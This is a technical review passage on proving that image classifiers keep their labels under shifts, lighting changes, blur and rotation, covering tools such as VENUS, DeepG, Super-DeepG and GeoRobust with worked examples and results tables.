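Pei and colleagues ran VeriVis on six ImageNet classifiers, five commercial image-recognition services and four networks that steer a car from camera pictures. Besides the six transformations in the table, they used erosion (which spreads dark areas), dilation (which spreads light areas), two kinds of smoothing, mirror reflection, and a patch covering part of the picture. For the steering networks, they counted a change of more than 0.1 in the output as a failure.

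All fifteen systems failed on some pictures. For each ImageNet classifier, an average of between 5% and 27% of the distinct rotations within two degrees changed the label, based on ten pictures per network. Ten pictures are too few for a precise estimate, but these rotations are much smaller than the 30 degrees in the tests by Engstrom and colleagues. Harmful brightness settings followed no obvious pattern, so testing only the two ends of the range would not have been enough.

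According to the abstract, VeriVis verified 31.7% of the test images on average. This figure matches the mean of four results for a single classifier, MobileNet, on 100,000 ImageNet pictures: 28.5% for median smoothing, 34.6% for erosion, 31.0% for dilation and 32.8% for reflection. It therefore does not cover rotation, shifts or lighting, or the other fourteen systems. Pei and colleagues compare these percentages with MobileNet's accuracy of 70.7%, but their test checks whether the label stays the same, not whether it is correct.

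VeriVis also reportedly found up to 64.8 times as many harmful brightness settings as gradient search. A higher count is expected, because VeriVis lists every failure while gradient search follows only a few paths. It would be fairer to count the pictures that had a failure but on which gradient search found none.

### A classifier written as a list of inequalities

Parameters that vary continuously cannot be checked one value at a time unless they are rounded. Kouvaros and Lomuscio instead translate the question into a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their tool, VENUS, passes the program to Gurobi, a commercial solver, which searches for values that satisfy the whole list.

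Extra layers in front of the network apply the transformation. For lighting, the extra layer computes αp + β for each pixel p, where α and β are variables with upper and lower limits. For shifts, each permitted shift d gets a binary variable δ_d. These variables must add up to 1, so exactly one shift applies. Each new pixel is the sum, over all shifts, of δ_d times the original pixel that shift d would put there. Shifts of up to one pixel in each direction need nine binary variables, and shifts of up to nine pixels need 361.

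Scaling works the same way, with one binary variable per factor. To shrink a picture by a factor of 2, the program averages each 2 by 2 block of pixels. To enlarge it by the same factor, the program copies each pixel into a 2 by 2 block.

The four-pixel row (0, 1, 0, 0) from the earlier example shows how the search works. The classifier labels the row A if x₂ − x₃ is above zero and B otherwise. The solver chooses between no shift (δ₀ = 1, δ₁ = 0) and a shift of one pixel to the right (δ₀ = 0, δ₁ = 1), so the new pixel values are x₂ = δ₀ and x₃ = δ₁. Label B requires δ₀ − δ₁ ≤ 0. The solver finds that δ₁ = 1 satisfies this, so the one-pixel shift changes the label. Brightening without clipping adds β to every pixel, so label B would require (1 + β) − β ≤ 0, or 1 ≤ 0. This is false for every β, so no amount of brightening changes the label.

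A real network also contains steps that are not linear. The most common is the ReLU, which outputs its input s if s is positive and 0 otherwise. Four inequalities capture it exactly, with r for the output, δ for a binary variable and M for a large constant:

r ≥ 0

r ≥ s

r ≤ s + Mδ

r ≤ M(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the second and third inequalities force r to equal s. If δ = 1, the first and last force r to be 0. For s = −3, the choice δ = 0 would require r to be both −3 and at least 0, so only δ = 1 and r = 0 remain. For s = 2, only δ = 0 and r = 2 work.

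The constant M must be large enough. With M = 1 and s = −3, neither value of δ works, although the real node would output 0. The solver would then report that no solution exists, and the user would wrongly conclude that the classifier is robust.

For max-pooling over a group of four values, the program requires the output y to be at least as large as each of them and uses two binary variables to choose which one y may not exceed:

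y ≤ x₁ + M(δ₁ + δ₂)

y ≤ x₂ + M(1 − δ₁ + δ₂)

y ≤ x₃ + M(1 + δ₁ − δ₂)

y ≤ x₄ + M(2 − δ₁ − δ₂)

For any choice of δ₁ and δ₂, the multiplier of M is zero in exactly one line. That line sets the limit, and the others have no effect. Earlier encodings used one binary variable per value, so they needed four here instead of two.

The last constraint requires a classification mistake, in which another class scores at least as high as the original class. Another group of binary variables encodes which class that is. Ten classes need four of these variables, with extra inequalities to exclude the original class and the six combinations that match no class.

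Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove that the classifier is locally transformationally robust for the image and range if and only if this program has no solution. Any solution gives a setting that causes a mistake. The search is complete in principle, but each ReLU adds a binary variable, which doubles the number of combinations the solver may have to examine.

### Combining transformations

The program for lighting is linear only because the original image is fixed, so the pixel value p in αp + β is a known number. If p could vary too, αp would be a product of two unknowns, which a linear program cannot contain. The method therefore checks one image at a time.

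The same difficulty arises when one transformation follows another. If a shift comes before a contrast change, the contrast factor α multiplies a pixel value that depends on the shift the solver chose. Kouvaros and Lomuscio state that their theorem holds for any finite chain of their transformations, but the constraints in their paper contain such products.

An extra variable w_d for each shift d removes the products in this case. It stands for α times δ_d, and the program requires

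α_min·δ_d ≤ w_d ≤ α_max·δ_d

and requires the w_d to add up to α. All w_d are then zero except the one for the chosen shift, which equals α. The new pixel is the sum of w_d times the shifted original pixels, plus β, which is linear again. Clipping can also be exact, since cutting v off at 1 gives the same result as 1 − ReLU(1 − v).

If a fixed image moves only sideways, by a fraction t of a pixel, each interpolated pixel value is linear in t, so a program could check a continuous sideways shift exactly, one pixel interval at a time. If the image also moves vertically by a fraction s, the formula is no longer linear because it contains the product of s and t. Rotation also makes the formula nonlinear, because it adds sines and cosines.

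Kouvaros and Lomuscio tried to encode interpolation but found that it needed too many binary variables, so they added a layer after the transformation that lets each pixel vary independently by up to a radius ρ. They suggest setting ρ to the variance of the image, which they say is enough to cover all interpolated versions. This can be too small, because pixel values between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, while a half-pixel shift of a full-contrast edge changes a pixel by 0.5. If ρ were 0.5, the layer would allow any image to become uniform grey.

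The noise layer also weakens the theorem, whose proof covers only a transformation followed by the classifier. With the layer added, the classifier is still provably robust to the whole-pixel transformation if no solution exists, but a solution may rely on noise that no shift or lighting change would produce.

### One hundred digits

Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested a single MNIST network with 1,481 nodes and 93% accuracy. They gave the solver 200 seconds for each of 100 digits that the network classified correctly. The table shows some of their results. "Settled" counts the digits for which the solver reached an answer, and "robust" counts how many of those it proved robust.

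| Transformation | Range | Settled | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift each way | −1 to 1 pixel | 5 | 0 |
| | −3 to 3 pixels | 63 | 0 |
| | −9 to 9 pixels | 90 | 0 |
| Shrinking | factor 2 to 3 | 97 | 0 |
| | factor 2 to 9 | 96 | 7 |
| Enlarging | factor 2 to 3 | 94 | 4 |
| | factor 2 to 7 | 97 | 2 |
| | factor 2 to 9 | 96 | 7 |
| Lighting | brightness 0.01 to 0.03, contrast 0.99 to 1.01 | 100 | 2 |
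| | brightness 0.1 to 0.5, contrast 0.7 to 1.3 | 100 | 2 |
| | brightness 0.1 to 0.7, contrast 0.5 to 1.5 | 97 | 0 |

The paper concludes that the network is fragile even under small transformations, but the evidence for one-pixel shifts is thin. The solver found that five of the 100 digits were not robust to these shifts and left the other 95 undecided.

Those 95 timeouts are odd, because shifts of up to one pixel produce only nine images, and running the network on all nine would have given the answer for each digit almost at once. VeriVis checked 400 shifts on the far larger VGG-19 in about nine seconds. With only the shift in the program, the solver would have known every pixel in each of the nine cases. The long running times suggest that the noise layer was active, which would have added 784 continuous unknowns.

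The lighting results support the same conclusion. In the narrowest range, no pixel changes by more than 0.04, yet 98 of the 100 digits failed. Raising the maximum brightness from 0.03 to 0.5 and widening the contrast range did not reduce the number of robust digits. If lighting had caused the failures, many more digits should have survived in the narrow range. Noise is a likely cause, but Kouvaros and Lomuscio do not give the radius they used or say whether the layer was part of the lighting tests. Running the network on the digits with only the solver's α and β applied would have shown whether lighting or noise caused the failures.

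Some of the counts contradict each other if every range was tested on the same 100 digits. A digit that keeps its label when shrunk by any factor from 2 to 9 also keeps it for any factor from 2 to 3. The solver settled 97 digits on the range from 2 to 3 and found none robust, so at most three can be robust from 2 to 9, but the table shows seven. The counts for enlarging conflict too, because at most five digits can be robust up to factor 7, but seven were reported as robust up to factor 9. Either the digits differed between runs or some answers were wrong.

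The scaling ranges are also unsuitable for testing small changes. The smallest factor, 2, already reduces a 28-pixel digit to 14 pixels, and a factor of 9 reduces it to about three. Taken literally, the formula for enlarging keeps the top left corner of the picture rather than its centre. At factor 7, the network's input would contain only the corner's 4 by 4 pixels, which are black in almost every MNIST digit, so no classifier could be expected to recognise the digit. The experiment did not include rotation, because the encoding has no constraints for it.

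Kouvaros and Lomuscio also used VENUS to produce training data. A network trained on the 60,000 ordinary MNIST images was 19% accurate on transformed ones. Adding more than 10,000 transformed images from VENUS and retraining raised this to 26%. Random guessing among the ten digits would give about 10%. They did not compare this with adding randomly transformed images, which take much less computation to make, so the solver may not have contributed to the gain.

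### Lighting that varies across the picture

Later work kept the idea of putting the transformation in front of the network and applied it to richer lighting changes. A shadow or a lamp at one side changes brightness by different amounts in different places. A bias field models this with polynomials of the pixel's position. For a row of n pixels, pixel i with value p becomes

p·(a₀ + a₁(i/n) + a₂(i/n)² + …) + b₀ + b₁(i/n) + b₂(i/n)² + …

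With only a₀ and b₀, the formula is an ordinary change in contrast and brightness. The term b₁ adds light that increases steadily from left to right. For a fixed image, every pixel is a linear function of the coefficients, even though the formula contains powers of the position. One extra layer whose weights contain the image and these powers can therefore encode the change exactly.

Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers*, analysed networks with up to 11 million parameters and 6.5 million ReLU nodes this way, including some trained on ImageNet and on medical scans. A simpler version became a benchmark in a yearly contest for verification tools. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, by Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), reports that the tools had five minutes per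 image to check a CIFAR-10 network with 45,000 nodes, whose only inputs were 16 coefficients.

The benchmark's limit of 0.06 applies to each coefficient, not to each pixel. If the 16 coefficients describe one third-order field over a two-dimensional picture, all of them have their full effect in the bottom right corner, where a pixel can change by up to 16 × 0.06 = 0.96. In the top left corner, a pixel can change by only slightly more than 0.06.

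An exact description of the lighting helps only if the rest of the method uses it. Many tools compute a lower and an upper limit for each node and pass them from layer to layer. In the four-pixel row, changing the brightness by up to λ in either direction leaves x₂ − x₃ at exactly 1. A tool that stores only the limits of x₂ and x₃ does not record that they change together, so it allows any difference between 1 − 2λ and 1 + 2λ. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, prove that this method gives exactly the same limits for brightness changes as for independent noise of the same size. Methods that store each node as a formula in the original parameters avoid much of this loss of precision.

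### Blur and camera shake

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the grid of weights is called a kernel. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, control the strength of the blur with a single number z from 0 to 1. The new pixel is

(1 − z) × original value + z × blurred value.

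If full blur changes a pixel's value from 0.8 to 0.5, the value at z = 0.4 is 0.68. The original and fully blurred images are both known in advance, so the formula is linear in z. The same construction works for sharpening and for motion blur in a fixed direction.

With one input instead of thousands, a verifier can split the range of z into smaller and smaller pieces. Its estimates get tighter as the pieces shrink, until it either proves each piece safe or finds a mistake. Splitting the ranges of 784 independent pixels in the same way would produce far too many pieces. Durand and colleagues count VENUS among the complete verifiers that work only for small networks. But a later version, which also tracks formulas through the network and splits the range of z, settled every case that Brückner and Lomuscio report for ResNet-18, which has 11.7 million adjustable numbers.

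They tested it on 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 pictures. The table shows how many kept their label at every strength up to the stated maximum. The verifier found a misclassification for each of the others.

| | 3×3 kernel, z up to 0.2 | 3×3 kernel, z up to 1 | 9×9 kernel, z up to 0.2 | 9×9 kernel, z up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform blur | 46 | 32 | 46 | 10 |
| Sharpening | 46 | 46 | 46 | 40 |
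| Motion blur, 0° | 47 | 42 | 45 | 19 |
| Motion blur, 45° | 46 | 40 | 46 | 17 |

For comparison, they reimplemented a 2022 method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed that lets each pixel vary independently between the lowest and highest values in its neighbourhood. It proved no picture robust on any of the four groups of networks, even with the smallest kernel. Replacing a rotation with a pixel limit causes the same loss.

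The proofs cover only this model of blur. At z = 0.5, it lays a sharp picture over a fully blurred one, which differs from the picture a camera takes when it shakes half as far. In *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, Duong, Nguyen and colleagues object that proofs for blur at 0 and 45 degrees leave out the directions in between. They let each weight in the kernel vary separately, which keeps the pixels linear in the parameters but no longer forces the weights to add up to 1. In their 5 by 5 example, 11 weights range from 0 to 1/5 and can add up to 2.2, so the permitted set also includes pictures more than twice as bright as the original.

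Duong and colleagues also add independent noise of up to 0.04 per pixel. Noise alone caused mistakes in 0% to 20% of cases, depending on the network, and noise combined with kernel changes caused mistakes in 65% to 99%. These results make it more plausible that a noise layer caused most of the failures in the 2018 experiment.

Some blurs have no exact linear form. The wildfire detector in *veriFIRE* (2026) uses a sensor whose blur depends on a spread σ and on the position of the light source, and neither enters the formula linearly. The team trained a second network to imitate the manufacturer's formula and placed it in front of the detector. They argue that the imitation error is negligible compared with the sensor's own noise, but a proof about the combined networks holds exactly only for the imitated blur.

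### Rounding inside the computer

Proofs of this kind usually treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, while a computer rounds after every operation. This rounding matters when two classes have nearly equal scores. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits slightly, within a set tolerance. One tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct.

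The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within the limits and the output to be checked with one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on another implementation. Enumeration runs the actual program, so it avoids the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic, but its result holds only for the software and hardware it ran on.

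## How can a whole interval of rotation angles be proved not to change the answer?

To prove that no rotation within a range changes a label, a program divides the range into short intervals of angles. For each interval, it computes limits on each pixel's value that hold at every angle in it. A second program, the network verifier, tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every image within those limits. In April 2026, Cohen and colleagues used this approach to prove that a small network classifies 98 of 100 MNIST digits correctly at every angle up to 30 degrees in either direction. The proportion of images proved is lower for photographs, even over narrower ranges.

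### Why the verifier needs an enclosure

Each pixel in a rotated image takes its value from a point in the original image, and that point moves along an arc as the angle changes. While the point stays between the same four pixels, the interpolated value changes smoothly. When it crosses into the next group of four, the interpolation formula changes and the slope of the curve can change abruptly. In a 30-degree rotation of an MNIST image, the point for a pixel at the middle of a side crosses about seven such borders.

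Most network verifiers accept only sets of images described by linear inequalities, which cannot exactly describe the curve formed by the rotated images. The program therefore replaces the curve with an enclosure, a larger set that contains every rotated image and can be described by linear inequalities. If the network labels everything in the enclosure correctly, it also labels every rotated image correctly. As with the pixel cube, any extra image in the enclosure can make the proof fail.

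### A row of three pixels

Suppose a row of pixels (0, 1, 0) moves right by t pixels, with t between 0 and 1. Bilinear interpolation turns it into (0, 1 − t, t). A classifier labels the row A if its pixels sum to more than 0.5, and B otherwise. The sum is always 1, so no shift in this range changes the label.

The simplest enclosure gives each pixel its own interval. The second and third pixels can then each take any value from 0 to 1, so their sum can be anything from 0 to 2. This enclosure contains the all-black row, which the classifier labels B, so the proof fails. Limits that are linear in t avoid this by expressing the second pixel as 1 − t and the third as t. The verifier can then add the two expressions and get 1 for every t.

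Separate intervals also work if the range of t is cut into enough pieces. On a piece of width w that starts at a, the second pixel is at least 1 − a − w and the third is at least a, so their sum is at least 1 − w. With three equal pieces, the sum is at least 2/3 on each piece, which is enough.

Linear limits can be loose where a pixel's value changes slope abruptly. Suppose the row can move up to one pixel in either direction, so that t runs from −1 to 1. The middle pixel then has the value 1 − |t|, which peaks at 1 when t = 0. The best line that stays below this curve is the constant 0, and the constant 1 is as good as any line above it. At t = 0 the limits therefore allow the middle pixel to be 0, although its true value is 1. Splitting the range at t = 0 removes the error, because the curve is exactly the line 1 + t on the left half and the line 1 − t on the right.

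The locations of the kinks are usually unknown, so a program cuts the range into equal pieces. If a piece of width w contains this kink, the gap between the two lines is at most w/2, so narrower pieces give tighter limits.

### DeepG, step by step

Balunović and colleagues built the tool DeepG in 2019, and several later methods start from it. DeepG treats the whole calculation from angle to pixel value as one function and encloses it between two lines on each interval. It finds the lower line as follows, and the upper line in the same way.

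First it picks some angles at random and computes the pixel's value at each. For one pixel of a handwritten digit and angles from 0 to π/4 (45 degrees), the samples were:

| Angle φ in radians | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

Next, DeepG solves a small linear program to find the line that is closest to the samples on average without rising above any of them. Here the line is 1.07 − 0.90φ, which passes through the first and last samples and below the other three. It may still be too high at angles that DeepG did not sample.

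To find out how much too high, DeepG computes a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the gap between the pixel's curve and the line can change per radian. If the gap at the middle of a piece of width w is r, then the gap anywhere in the piece is at least

r − L·w/2.

For example, with r = 0.01, L = 2 and w = 0.1, the gap is at least −0.09, so the line is at most 0.09 too high in that piece. DeepG keeps splitting the piece with the worst limit until it has determined the largest excess to within a chosen tolerance. In the example, the tolerance was 0.02 and the largest excess lay between 0.08 and 0.10.

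Finally, DeepG lowers the line by 0.10, to 0.97 − 0.90φ. This line is below the pixel's value at every angle in the interval. Random sampling affects only how tight the limits are, because this last step makes them valid whichever angles were sampled.

The network verifier DeepPoly takes the two lines for every pixel and computes linear limits on each node, layer by layer, up to the scores. This adds more error, because a ReLU also has a kink. If the ReLU's input s lies between −1 and 1, the lowest line above its output is (s + 1)/2, which allows an output of 0.5 at s = 0, where the true output is 0. A proof can therefore fail because the limits on the pixels or inside the network are too loose.

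The table shows some of the 2019 results as shares of the images that each network classified correctly before any transformation. The attack tried 100 random transformations per image. The interval method sets separate limits for each pixel, and the researchers let it run for about as long as DeepG.

| Dataset and transformation | Fooled by the attack | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
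|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 0.0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, shift up to 2 pixels each way | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° with shearing up to 2% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 54.2% |

### Bounding one operation at a time

Another approach is to write the transformation as extra layers in front of the network, as the exact encodings for shifts and lighting do, and use an existing verifier to bound each operation in turn. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) built Semantify-NN this way in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*. It needs no new verifier, because any program that handles pixel noise can treat the angle or the brightness as an input. It also covers colour changes, such as changes of hue. Changing the hue moves the red, green and blue values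 along straight segments with kinks between them, which a layer of ReLUs reproduces exactly.

For rotation, this approach loses precision at every step. Suppose a picture moves diagonally, by t to the right and t down. Bilinear interpolation gives one of the four neighbouring pixels the weight t(1 − t), which never exceeds 0.25 for t between 0 and 1. Bounding t and 1 − t separately gives each a maximum of 1, so the computed bound on their product is also 1. Using linear bounds for each operation reduces this error but does not remove it.

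Balunović and colleagues gave DeepPoly linear limits for each addition and multiplication in the transformation, then compared these with DeepG's limits for the whole calculation.

| Transformation | Intervals | Linear limits per operation | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift up to 0.25 pixel | 0% | 14% | 90% |
| Scaling up to 4% | 0% | 23% | 75% |
| Shearing up to 10% | 0% | 12% | 38% |

Mohapatra and colleagues recover some precision by splitting the parameter range, which enlarged the ranges they could certify by 100% to 300%. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) also splits the range, and introduces a tool named FGV ("fast geometric verifier"). FGV uses separate intervals for each pixel, but processes all pixels at once on a graphics card. It computes lower and upper limits for where each pixel comes from, then for the interpolation weights, and then for the interpolated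 images. The calculation is fast enough to repeat throughout training, which was its main purpose.

The method works well on a CIFAR-10 network trained to suit FGV. Cohen and colleagues report that it certified 63.2% of pictures for rotations of up to 10 degrees, taking about one second per picture and splitting the range into 100,000 intervals of 0.0002 degrees. It did much worse on the CIFAR-10 network from the DeepG experiments. The last column of the next table shows results for Super-DeepG, Cohen and colleagues' own tool.

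| | FGV | FGV | FGV | FGV | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval size | 0.002° | 0.0002° | 0.00002° | 0.000002° | 1° |
| Certified | 6% | 19% | 23% | 23% | 65% |
| Seconds per picture | 0.57 | 5.39 | 44.4 | 443 | 1.90 |

Cohen and colleagues do not explain the plateau at 23%, which is puzzling because at least 65% of these pictures are robust over the whole range. As the intervals shrink, the limits on each pixel close in on its true value, and the limits on the scores should close in on the true scores. Every robust picture would therefore pass eventually in exact arithmetic. FGV may need still finer intervals, or rounding may be the obstacle. A rotation of 0.000002 degrees moves a point 16 pixels from the centre by about half a millionth of a pixel, but neighbouring single-precision numbers just below 16 are about a millionth apart.

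### Several lines for each pixel

Batten and colleagues give each pixel several lower lines and several upper lines instead of cutting the range into more pieces. The pixel's value must lie above all the lower lines and below all the upper ones. To find two lower lines, their program divides the interval into two parts and fits one line to the samples in each part. Each line must stay below the samples in the whole interval, not just those in its own part. As in DeepG, the program then lowers each line by an upper bound on how far it could rise above the pixel's value.

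For the middle pixel of the moving row, the two upper lines 1 + t and 1 − t follow the curve 1 − |t| exactly. Extra lines can't raise the lower limit above 0 at t = 0, because any line that stays below the curve at both ends is at or below 0 in the middle. The enclosure therefore still contains the all-black row at t = 0, and the proof that the sum exceeds 0.5 fails. Splitting the interval at t = 0 makes the proof succeed. Several lines can describe any convex shape (one without dents), but they can't follow a curve that dents inward.

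The improvement over single lines is still large when a program handles the whole range at once. Batten and colleagues tested 50 MNIST digits, allowing up to 30 minutes per digit. On a small convolutional network, using two lines on each side instead of single lines raised the share of digits certified from 20% to 48% for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and from 0% to 32% for shifts of up to 0.15. The average time per digit fell in both cases because the tighter enclosure left the solver VENUS with less to search.

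The gain is smaller when the range is already split. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, divided into ten pieces, DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified digits. With VENUS, single lines certified 90.8% and two lines 92.9%. The rise from 87.8% to 90.8% came from a better network verifier and an added rule that pixel values stay within their permitted range. For small combined rotations and shears on CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures are 54.2%, 65.0% and 66.0%, so nearly all the improvement came from the verifier and the pixel rule rather than the second line.

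Batten and colleagues argue that adding lines takes less computation than adding pieces, because each piece requires another run of the network verifier. That holds for a slow and precise verifier such as VENUS, but with a fast verifier on a graphics card, many pieces with single lines worked better.

### Super-DeepG

Super-DeepG computes the same kind of limits as DeepG but replaces the two slow steps, the linear program and the repeated splitting, with formulas that a graphics card can evaluate for all pixels at once.

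The best line below a set of samples always touches at least one of them, since otherwise it could move up. Super-DeepG therefore takes each sample in turn and finds the best line through it. In the worked example, the slopes from the first sample to the other four are −0.1, −0.2, −0.475 and −0.9. A line through the first sample stays below the rest only if its slope is −0.9 or lower, so the best one is 1.07 − 0.90φ, the same line as before but found without a solver. A line through the second sample cannot stay below all the others, because it would have to fall gently to stay below the first and steeply to stay below the last.

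For the correction, Super-DeepG divides the interval into N equal cells from the start and applies the Lipschitz limit to all of them at once. To be as precise as DeepG with tolerance ε on an interval of width w, it needs

N ≥ L·w/(2ε).

One MNIST setting with L = 29, intervals of 1 degree and a tolerance of 0.001 required about 250 cells. Another, with intervals of 6 degrees and a tolerance of 0.0001, required 14,500.

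The next table gives the main results. All shares are out of 100 test images, including those the network gets wrong without any transformation. In comparisons with DeepG, both tools used equivalent settings.

| Dataset and transformation | Interval size | Correct without change | Certified by Super-DeepG | Seconds, Super-DeepG | Seconds, DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 6° | 98% | 86% | 1.14 | 48.4 |
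| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 1° | 98% | 98% | 0.40 | 210.7 |
| MNIST, shift up to 1 pixel each way | 0.2 pixel | 99% | 98% | 1.34 | 460.9 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 1° | 74% | 65% | 7.58 | 2,389.7 |
| TinyImageNet, rotation up to 5° | 0.02° | 59% | 18% | 3.73 | not run |

In the table rows that include both tools, DeepG certified the same share of images as Super-DeepG. DeepG cannot use a graphics card, so it ran on an older 20-core processor, while Super-DeepG ran on a Tesla V100 graphics card. The largest speed-up, 526-fold, therefore reflects both a better algorithm and faster hardware, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Cohen and colleagues also note that DeepG was slower on their machine than in the original experiments.

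In the first two rows, cutting the intervals from 6 degrees to 1 degree raised the certified share from 86% to 98%, which is every digit the network classifies correctly. Tightening the limits in other ways helped much less. At 6 degrees, using more than ten samples per interval brought no noticeable gain, and using 25,000 cells instead of 250 for the correction helped only slightly. The two-line method of Batten and colleagues certified 91 of the same 100 digits with 6-degree intervals, compared with 86 for Super-DeepG, but Super-DeepG's simpler limits certified more at 1 degree.

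The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in the table had an advantage because Balunović and colleagues, who supplied them, trained each one on noise and on images altered by the transformation under test. Cohen and colleagues call them "PGD" networks and discuss them as networks without geometric training. The only network in the table that had no such training was the one for TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. That network came from the yearly contest for verification tools. Super-DeepG certified 36% of the TinyImageNet pictures for scaling by up to 2% and 48% for shearing by up to 2%, so the low figure of 18% is specific to rotation. FGV certified 10% for the same rotations and ran out of memory on smaller intervals.

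### Unproved cases

A verifier can fail to certify an image even when the classifier is robust on it. In the MNIST results, the verifier failed to certify 12 of the 98 correctly classified digits with 6-degree intervals, but certified all 12 with 1-degree intervals.

On CIFAR-10, most of the uncertified pictures do fail. The 65 certified pictures are 87.8% of the 74 that the network gets right, the same share that Balunović and colleagues reported in 2019. Their random attack fooled 10.8%, or eight of 74. If both teams tested the same pictures, only one of the nine uncertified pictures is undecided, so finer intervals could certify at most one more.

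The gap is much wider for TinyImageNet, where the network classifies 59 pictures correctly and Super-DeepG certifies 18 of them for rotation. The results include no attack on the other 41, so they don't show how many the network would misclassify at some angle.

A solver can also report a counterexample that isn't a real failure. For shearing on a two-layer network, Batten and colleagues report 20% of digits verified and 80% "falsified" with single lines, and 26% verified and 74% falsified with two lines. If both tests used the same 50 digits, at least three changed from falsified to verified. A sheared digit that the network really misclassified would lie in both enclosures, so it could not have been verified with the tighter one. Those counterexamples must therefore have been images that no shear produces.

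VENUS is complete only for the enclosure it receives, which can contain images that no real rotation or shear produces. Confirming a failure therefore requires applying an actual transformation to the original image and running the network on the result.

### Larger networks

The standard DeepG tests used networks of 9,618 nodes for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 45,216 nodes for CIFAR-10. Balunović and colleagues also tested two larger CIFAR-10 networks, with rotations of at most 2 degrees in either direction.

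| | ResNet-Tiny | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 312,000 | 558,000 |
| Accuracy without change | 83.8% | 40.2% |
| Certified, of the correctly classified | 91.1% | 82.2% |
| Seconds per picture in the verifier | 528 | 1,652 |

Computing the limits on the pixels took 25 seconds on average for these networks, so nearly all the time went into the network verifier. The share for ResNet-18 is high, but the training that made its proofs easier also left it wrong on most unchanged pictures. Only about a third of all pictures were both correctly classified and certified.

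Errors also build up with depth, since each layer computes its limits from limits that are already too loose. Exact solvers such as VENUS avoid these errors but often run out of time. On a network with six layers of 256 nodes, VENUS certified 2% of digits for rotations of up to 15 degrees and reported counterexamples for 32%. The remaining 66% were undecided after up to 30 minutes each, even with two lines per pixel.

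With Super-DeepG, the computation needed to find pixel limits is no longer the main obstacle for small networks. The method still depends on the network verifier, and the largest network it was tested on has only five convolutional layers followed by two ordinary ones.

### More parameters at once

Combining transformations multiplies the work. If the correction step uses N cells for one parameter, it needs N^d for d parameters. With 250 cells per parameter, two parameters need 62,500 cells and four need almost four billion. The number of intervals also multiplies, and the verifier has to run on each one. Shifts of up to one pixel in each direction, in steps of 0.2 pixel, make 100 pieces. Adding rotation of up to 30 degrees either way, in 1-degree steps, would make 6,000.

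DeepG's adaptive splitting avoids some of this work because it refines only the cells that need it. Balunović and colleagues could therefore certify MNIST digits for four parameters together: rotation of up to 5 degrees, scaling of up to 5%, contrast changes of up to 5% and brightness changes of up to 0.01. DeepG certified 34.0% of the correctly classified digits, although the random attack caused none of them to be misclassified. With five parameters in narrower ranges, including rotation of up to 2 degrees and shearing of up to 2%, it certified 72.0%, so the widths of the ranges matter as much as the number of parameters. The largest combinations tested with Super-DeepG were shifts in two directions.

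### Searching the margin directly

Other methods study how the margin depends on the transformation's parameters instead of on the pixels. A combination of rotation, scaling and shift has only four parameters, however large the network is, so a program can search a four-dimensional box for the point with the lowest margin. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a tool called GeoRobust.

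GeoRobust runs the network at the centre of the box, cuts the box into thirds and runs the network at the new centres. It then repeats this on the pieces most likely to contain a lower margin, either because they are large or because the margin at their centres is low. Since it only needs the network's outputs, it works on any architecture. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, it took 2.4 seconds per picture for one parameter and 4.5 seconds for four.

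The search also estimates how low the margin can go. The estimate is the lowest margin found so far, minus the steepest slope measured times the distance from the centre to the edge of that piece. If the lowest margin is 0.8, the steepest slope is 0.1 per degree and the edge is 2 degrees from the centre, the estimate is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. GeoRobust counts the picture as verified when the estimate is above zero.

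This is weaker than the proofs above because a slope measured between tested points can be lower than the steepest slope between them. If the margin were 0.8 at every tested angle, the measured slope would be zero and the estimate would stay at 0.8, even if the margin fell below zero between two of those angles. Such dips occur: Engstrom and colleagues found photographs that a classifier gets wrong at one angle and right at angles on either side. DeepG computes its slope limit from the formula for the transformation instead of measuring it, so it cannot miss a dip in a pixel's value.

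If the margin has a Lipschitz constant K, the search eventually reaches the lowest margin, but the number of rounds can grow in proportion to (K/ε)ⁿ, where n is the number of parameters and ε is the permitted error. If one parameter needs 100 rounds, four could need 100 million. GeoRobust's running times are short because it stops at a preset limit.

Wang and colleagues ran it on 18 ImageNet classifiers for combined rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scaling of up to 10%. The table shows five of the classifiers. BEiT and Swin are vision transformers.

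| Network | Parameters | No change | Correct under the worst transformation found | Counted as verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 22 million | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 million | 79.4% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
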